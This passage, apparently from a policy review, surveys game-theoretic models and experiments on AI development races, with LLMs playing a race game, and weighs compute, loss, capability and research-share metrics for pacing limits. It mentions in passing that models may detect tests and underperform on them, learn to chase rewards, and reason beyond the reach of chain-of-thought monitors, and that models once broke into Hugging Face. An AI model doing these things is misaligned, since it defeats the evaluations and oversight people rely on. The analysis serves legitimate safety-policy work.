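The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing, and the condition no longer depends on the discount rate. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and time in years, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, or almost a 10% chance of disaster every year. At any lower hazard, both firms would rather race together than pace together. The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits. As Fudenberg and Koh note, firms that also cared about the harm to society would be easier to keep to a safe pace.

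Even above the threshold, it does not follow that firms will pace. Suppose that the hazard is 0.15 and the discount rate 0.3, and that each firm has to choose once and for all. These are the firms' values, in multiples of their current yearly profit:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both firms prefer the 5 they each get if both pace to the 4 they each get if both race, but in a single, final choice each would race whatever the other did. Pacing becomes an equilibrium only because the firms can change their choice later. If each firm can see the other's progress immediately, a firm that starts to race will soon have a rival that races too, so it can expect 4 instead of the 10 it would get by racing alone. The simplest strategy that sustains pacing is to pace as long as both firms have always paced, and to race forever once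 either has raced.

Racing also remains an equilibrium. If the firms are level and one keeps racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm. A firm that is ahead can reduce it, but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, since its rival does not slow down too. That is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions:

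| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 a year | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.1 to 0.25 a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 a year | Pacing only |

If the hazard grows with distance, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. In one such case in the middle region, a firm has a small lead over a rival that never stops racing. Slowing down until the rival catches up would be worth 0.3396 times the firm's initial yearly profit, while racing at once would be worth 0.3448 times that profit. Racing is worth only about 1.5% more, but that is enough to keep both firms racing.

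Whether a prohibition needs penalties depends on the region. In the middle region, each firm wants to pace if the other does, so an agreement might hold without fines as long as each can see what the other is doing. In the lowest region, both firms would want to break the agreement, and only an outside penalty could make them keep it.

Pacing also has to start early enough. When two firms are level with each other and already above the threshold, their existing models stay dangerous during a pause, and their profits do not grow. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, the firms would accept a pause of up to about one year for safety to catch up. If catching up would take longer, the value of waiting falls below 4, and they race.

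Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the growth firms give up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.04 and 0.10, so at a hazard of 0.15 pacing is the only equilibrium. This effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance. Racing then remains an equilibrium at low enough risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

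The most profitable arrangement for the firms is not necessarily the safest. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under some conditions, which the example meets, both firms can earn more by taking long turns at risky development than by pacing. So even where firms can cooperate without a regulator, they might agree to something the public would reject.

### When firms can hide their progress

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately, but real developers often use AI models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a fixed lag, L. A new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only after this lag. A firm that races secretly can therefore build up a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing too.

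For the example with a hazard of 0.15, the value of secretly racing comes to 10 − 6e^(−0.1L). With no lag this is 4, less than the 5 from pacing. It reaches 5 at a lag of about 1.8 years, and beyond that pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
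| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Secrecy does the most damage just above the lower limit, where the firms gain little from pacing and a small head start is enough to tempt them. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting evaluators from METR, an independent tester of AI models. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan. Such evaluators cannot penalise firms themselves, but in this model the penalty is the rival's response, and their presence makes that response come sooner.

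The assumption that internal models are harmless is doubtful, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The calculation shows how secrecy affects the temptation to race, but it leaves out the danger from the hidden models.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops development cannot resume it. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first. In the newer model, firms can resume development, so a firm loses less by slowing down first.

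### A weak rule on one party

Developers also depend on other companies to adapt general models to particular uses such as medicine or law. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) examine the effects of a safety standard that applies only to the adapting company.

One company, the generalist, builds an AI model and brings it to some level of safety. A second company, the specialist, then adapts the model and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company pays for its own safety work, and its cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest case, the cost equals that square, and revenue equals the final safety level.

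Suppose the generalist and the specialist split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, the level falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that standard. The generalist knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it does no safety work. The specialist does all of it, barely breaks even, and stops at the required minimum.

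| | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss can be larger. If the companies split the revenue evenly, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the standard. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this one-dimensional game some weak standard lowers safety however the companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. They find the same effect in simulations where the companies also choose how well the product performs.

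In the last row of the table, the rule covers both companies. Each would do more for safety if it could rely on the other, but the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it had promised. The rule makes both promises credible, so safety doubles and both companies earn more.

Both results depend on customers paying for safety. If they did not, neither company would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak standard could not lead them to do less. The model also assumes strict penalties, so it covers only cases where companies obey.

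### Could states choose a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a state would stop developing superintelligence while its rival continued depends on how bad a disaster would be. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Critics of a ban on it often say that no state would stop unless its rival did too.

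In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to pause or to race. Pausing is perfectly safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, a figure based on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, especially when technological uncertainty is low.

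Take two equally capable states, the full winner's advantage (W = 1) and low uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses then wins 82% of the time. If C = 2, the payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **A races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

In the situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", each state does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. In this example, Trust applies when the cost C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses even when the other races. When one state has a clear lead, a fourth possibility is that the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees racing as its only chance to win.

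A smaller advantage for the winner or greater uncertainty about the technology lowers both limits. If racing raises the chance of winning only to 68%, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The weakest part of the argument is the model's assumption that a pause removes all risk and that one of the states still builds a safe superintelligence afterwards. A state that doubted anyone could ever build one safely would see less to gain from waiting.

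Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that leaders now fear a disaster more than losing the race. President Trump's remarks about winning at AI suggest that he does not.

### Where the models disagree

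The models differ most on the effects of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information usually makes a race more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it is what allows firms to pace themselves. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. The kind of information also matters, because a firm has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, but a reason not to if it knows the rival is keeping to an agreed speed. Evaluators inside a company would learn both how capable its models are and whether it is complying, so it may be better for them to report compliance than capabilities.

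Responding to a rival helps only if the race is still undecided. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, one unsafe round can decide who gets the whole prize, so retaliation comes too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits change gradually with the gap between the firms, so a short head start brings only a small gain. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether a leader in AI can reach a point where nobody can catch up, as some expect from recursive self-improvement. If so, a rule would have to prevent the first breach, because no response could undo the lead.

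The two models in which competitors may restrain themselves, by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues, have only two players. In models where the number of competitors can vary, more competitors usually means more danger, and Roussel and colleagues expect the same of their own model. With five or six frontier developers, a developer that doubts any one of the others might itself race, and no one has yet shown that pacing would last under those conditions.

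The models also differ in how much those who cause a disaster lose by it. Han's unsafe teams lose their earnings, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose their future profits. Only Roussel's states can lose more than they hoped to win, so a large enough loss can make a state pause even if the others don't. None of the models includes harm to the public separately. When a model predicts that developers will race because the risk is low, the risk is low relative to what they stand to gain. The public may still want a prohibition then, but the developers would have no reason of their own to keep to it.

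## Experiments in which people and language models play the AI race

The models in the previous section rely on assumptions about how developers respond to danger and to one another. Two studies from 2026 instead let people, and then language models, make the choices in a game based on Han and colleagues' AI race. Neither study included a prohibition, but economists have tested enforceable rules in other laboratory contests.

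### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round itself:

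| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind had no risk of a setback and kept the few points earned in the rounds.

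Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. But people in both groups played unsafe about 56% of the time, and their attitudes to risk made no detectable difference to how often they did so.

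Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10% group, whose members played unsafe 64% of the time. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The 10% and 60% groups also differed in that the 10% group played months later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

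The researchers then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe right after their rival did. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to play unsafe next. But this result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis includes what players did in the first round. The effect disappears for players who had just played unsafe themselves. Necker found some separate support in an experiment where people competed at a task over two rounds. Those who lost the first round cheated more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less.

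The link between a player's move and the rival's last move may not be purely a reaction either. Each move depends on the whole history of the race, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link as causal. When they also allow for each pair having its own general level of unsafe play, the estimated link is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance.

If people play unsafe mainly in response to their rivals, reassuring them about rivals may improve safety more than warning them about risk. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no visible effect, although it made the expected payoff from constant unsafe play much lower. A ban could provide that reassurance, but only if developers could see that others were complying. In the experiment, players could see every move their rival had made, but real developers cannot. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest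 testing monitoring, commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns next.

The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real AI disaster could also harm careful rivals and the public. People might be more cautious if they could harm others, or less cautious if others bore most of the harm. The experiment does not show which would happen.

### Why one unsafe move is so tempting

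To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed four simple strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

With only the first two strategies and a maximum risk of 60%, a player's average earnings are:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
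|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Two safe players each earn 59 points, which is half the prize plus 1 point in each of nine rounds. For any maximum risk between about 52% and 92%, each player does best by matching the rival, so safe–safe and unsafe–unsafe are both Nash equilibria.

When players can use conditional strategies, Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can make one unsafe move at the start, play safe from then on, and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race, the chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, or about 7%, and the player earns about 103 points on average instead of 59.

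At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, every equilibrium strategy starts with an unsafe move, and two players who use these strategies make unsafe moves throughout the game. At 90%, the equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe. Neither player then makes an unsafe move, because the other would respond to it.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated an evolving population like the one in Han and colleagues' model. If players reliably copy the more successful strategy, nearly all play is unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and almost none is at 90%. Real people played the same way at 60% as at 90%. The simulation comes close to the data only when copying is much less reliable, with a player comparing two strategies 50 points apart picking the better one 62% of the time. But the researchers tuned this reliability to fit the same data, so the match is weak evidence that people used the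 model's four strategies.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Several of the models are small, cheap versions, and developers have since released stronger ones. The table shows how often each model played unsafe in the first five rounds and which fact about the race best predicted its unsafe moves.

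| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None clear |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

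People's play also varied much more than any one model's. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar races with a clustering algorithm, they found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, while every race Claude Opus 5 played fell into two.

These differences could mislead researchers who test policies on simulated developers. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but it responded little to its rival's last move. A researcher who used it to test a transparency rule might wrongly conclude that developers don't care what their rivals do. Claude Opus 5 would make warnings look more effective than they are, because it played unsafe almost all the time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%.

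A simulation in which models play "cautious" and "bold" executives would mostly reflect what the researcher had written in the prompt. Pham and colleagues gave models descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to unsafe play.

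A model can also give sensible-looking answers without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Its play also changed with the story used to present the same rules. None of its moves were unsafe in a story about technology companies, but up to about 33% were in other stories. Pham and colleagues do not report the same test for the seven newer models, so it is unclear how much such errors affected them.

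The team also ran races between three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, although most theoretical models predict more danger in larger races. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe much more often in these races than in the two-company game, where it did so about 55% of the time. But the extra rivals may not explain the difference, because the larger races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and size.

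### Contests with an enforceable rule

The most informative experiment with an enforceable rule concerns doping in sport. *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests* (Wu, 2019) reports the experiment, in which 270 people competed in groups of three. A journal version appeared as *Conditional pension funds to combat cheating in sporting contests* (2020).

Each group played three contests. In each one, the players added up numbers, and those who solved more sums got a larger share of 600 points. Before starting, a player could choose to cheat, which raised their score by 20%. One set of groups faced no penalty. In the others, a player who cheated had a 30% chance of being caught, and Wu set the penalties so that the expected loss would be about the same for each type of penalty.

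| Penalty after detection | Decisions to cheat | Average sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 9.4 |
| Loss of that contest's prize money | 17.5% | 8.9 |
| Exclusion from the next contest | 31% | 9.9 |
| Loss of a fund holding 35% of all prize money | 11% | 9.7 |

All three penalties cut cheating sharply, and none significantly reduced the number of sums players solved. Players kept competing, but mostly by permitted means. The difference between the fine and the fund may be due to chance.

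Excluding cheaters from the next contest worked about as well as the other penalties until the last contest, when 60% of players cheated because there was no later contest to be excluded from. The threat of exclusion from later competition might likewise fail to deter a developer that expected the winner of the current AI race to be impossible to catch.

The success of Wu's fine depended on how little cheating earned. A player of average ability who solves nine sums, against two honest rivals who do the same, receives 200 points. Cheating raises this to about 232, a gain of 32, but a 30% chance of losing all 232 means an average loss of about 70.

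In the AI race game, the temptation to break the rules is much larger, because one unsafe move can turn a tie worth 50 points into a win worth 100. If the risk of a setback were low and the chance of detection were again 30%, the fine for the first unsafe move would have to be about 167 points, more than the whole prize. A fine that started small and grew with each breach would not deter players, because the first breach is enough to win the race.

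*Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) analyzes a theoretical contest between a stronger and a weaker player. In the model, the leader has more reason to cheat when audits are rare, and the player behind has more reason when audits are frequent. A rule-maker with few inspectors can therefore deter cheating more efficiently by basing audits on players' positions than by auditing everyone equally often.

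The effect of a fine also depends on who pays it. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025), two-person teams competed for a prize of 90 points, with 248 people in the main experiment. In each team, a contestant chose how much effort to pay for and kept two thirds of the team's winnings, while a manager received the rest. Both said whether they wanted the team to cheat, and the computer carried out one of their choices at random. Cheating doubled the effect of the contestant's effort and had a 25% chance of being detected.

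With a fine of 65 points, the expected fine for cheating was about 16 points. This was more than a contestant who paid the whole fine could gain by cheating, which was at most about 12. The manager stood to gain 5 and paid none of the fine. When Wu and Bayer made the manager pay a third of it, the manager's expected fine became 5.4, just above the gain, and cheating fell. With a fine of 55, the manager's expected share was only 4.6, and sharing the fine made no difference. Slightly more than 60% of decisions were to cheat in every version except the one with the shared 65-point fine. By the same logic, a fine on an AI company may do little to restrain executives who profit from speed and pay none of the fine.

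## What to limit when the competitors are AI developers

In Wu's contests, a player cheated by making a single choice that the computer recorded, so nobody could dispute what counted as a breach. AI developers, however, improve their models through thousands of decisions about data, algorithms, hardware and staff, and a rule-maker has to choose something in that process to limit. The limit should be clear enough for an outsider to tell who has crossed it. It should also apply to something closely related to the danger, and developers should not be able to comply with it formally without changing what they do.

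### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before starting. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define the frontier models whose developers have special safety duties.

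Such laws assume that more training means a more capable model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this link was weakening because companies were turning from larger training runs to models that reason at length before they answer. The link looked weaker still in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes training after the first stage, and Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

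A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs therefore leaves out some of the models that lawmakers most wanted to cover. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on this threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects that this change would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

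Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would make up for about two years of progress. Capping training runs at 10^26 might not slow anyone down even now. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that in a single run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. Limiting a company's total research compute is therefore different from limiting each run.

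### Pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed limiting what training achieves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

Researchers calculate the loss on text that they kept out of the model's training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. If the model always assigned that token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

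OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to recognise more often when someone is testing them.

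He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Further limits and milestones would follow. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

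Such a limit could matter within months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reduce its loss from 0.732 to 0.70 in about eleven weeks, instead of almost a year and a half at the older rate.

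Loss has advantages as a limit. It is a single number, it does not hit a ceiling as most benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold does not account for. Ajeya Cotra called it a natural metric for limits in a comment included in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

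But losses reported by different companies are not directly comparable. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own scale, far below the 0.68 at which Pachocki expects new capabilities, yet nobody thinks it was more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies test on different text and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the first model has a loss per token of 0.70 and the second 0.47. Researchers can correct for the difference in tokens by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could also quite easily build one test set for all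 the companies.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss is fixed before reinforcement learning starts, so it cannot register what a model learns there. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are his figures, as reproduced in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post:

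| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, compared with a gain of 4.7 points between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in 2026. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

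The relationship between loss and capability has also changed over time. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the later stage of training. A change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens may have distorted this comparison. Since early 2026, loss has fallen much faster, but capability scores have not sped up as much. A limit on either stage of training alone would have targeted the wrong stage for part of the past four years.

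Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. It could change how quickly the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining, or train for another objective alongside predicting the next token. The finished product would be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but if it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite.

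A less obvious version would be enough to evade a limit. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of e^(−50), its average loss rises by about 0.05, so a model that should score 0.68 would score 0.73. An auditor who checked the loss on each token would find this at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler tricks exist. They also say it may be unclear what counts as a trick, because a company might have good reasons to change its training objective. Still, they think loss is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

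The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards riskier training. They would apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which would make mistakes in that training matter more. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own reward scheme, and Kaplan argues that a mistake in even one of them can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want.

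He supported this with results from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest.

Kaplan concedes that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. And the comparison mainly varies the strength of the base model, whereas his prediction is about greatly increasing reinforcement learning. More pretraining carries a risk too. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that pretraining also improves the AI systems that monitor them. He judges that capping pretraining alone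 is the greater risk, but no one has tested which risk is greater.

### Measured capability

A limit could instead apply to what the finished model can do. This kind of limit is closest to Lifland and colleagues' definition of pacing, and AI developers have used it the longest. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied required safeguards to capability levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

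Capability scores reflect gains from every stage of training. Kaplan argues that they are also harder to game than loss. To get a lower score, a company must either make its product worse or deceive the testers, and auditors would have a better chance of catching that. But a company could train a model to do badly only on tests, and a model that can detect a test might do badly on it without being instructed to.

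The more basic difficulty is that suitable tests are running out. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR rates a model by how long a human would need for the tasks it can complete. As models improve, testers need longer tasks, and having people complete them all for comparison becomes impractical. The paper adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones.

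It also adds tasks that require judgement, where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model might seem nearly able to replace a researcher if the threshold is based on coding, but would seem far from it if the threshold is based on judgement.

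The choice of tasks can change the result by more than a factor of ten. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A limit set at 40 hours of work on the benchmark-based measure would be little more than one hour on OpenAI's. A rule would have to name the exact tests, which would give developers a reason to train for them or to avoid doing well on them.

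### The research itself

Compute, loss and capability are all properties of a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both most worried about recursive self-improvement with too little human oversight, which is a process. So a rule might limit that process directly.

One measure is the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI had already published a related number. In September, it counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

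A limit on this ratio would be easy to evade. If a rule allowed three agent-workdays per human workday, OpenAI could comply by increasing its human workdays by about 3%, without switching off any agents. The ratio also doesn't measure how useful the agents' work was.

A rule could use the resulting speed of research instead, but that is hard even for insiders to estimate. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In its assessment, METR wrote that much of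 the evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative so that competitors could not learn from it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a developer may spend on capabilities. This category covers any job that helps to make models better, including experiments, data preparation, training and the work of internal coding agents, even if the job also benefits safety. The developer would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

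They admit that this category has no crisp definition and many edge cases. A company could label a capabilities project as safety work, or run it on someone else's computers. A limit set as a share of compute also weakens as the company grows. If its total compute grows to 3.3 times the original amount, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. The rule would therefore have to limit the absolute amount as well.

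Rules could also limit when developers may use a finished model. A ban on public release would protect customers, but the company could still use the model internally to build the next one. Amodei has therefore suggested a cooling-off period, in which developers would have to wait some number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A date is much clearer than a capability score, although someone would still have to decide which models are new and strong enough for the rule to cover.

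### What developers would do instead

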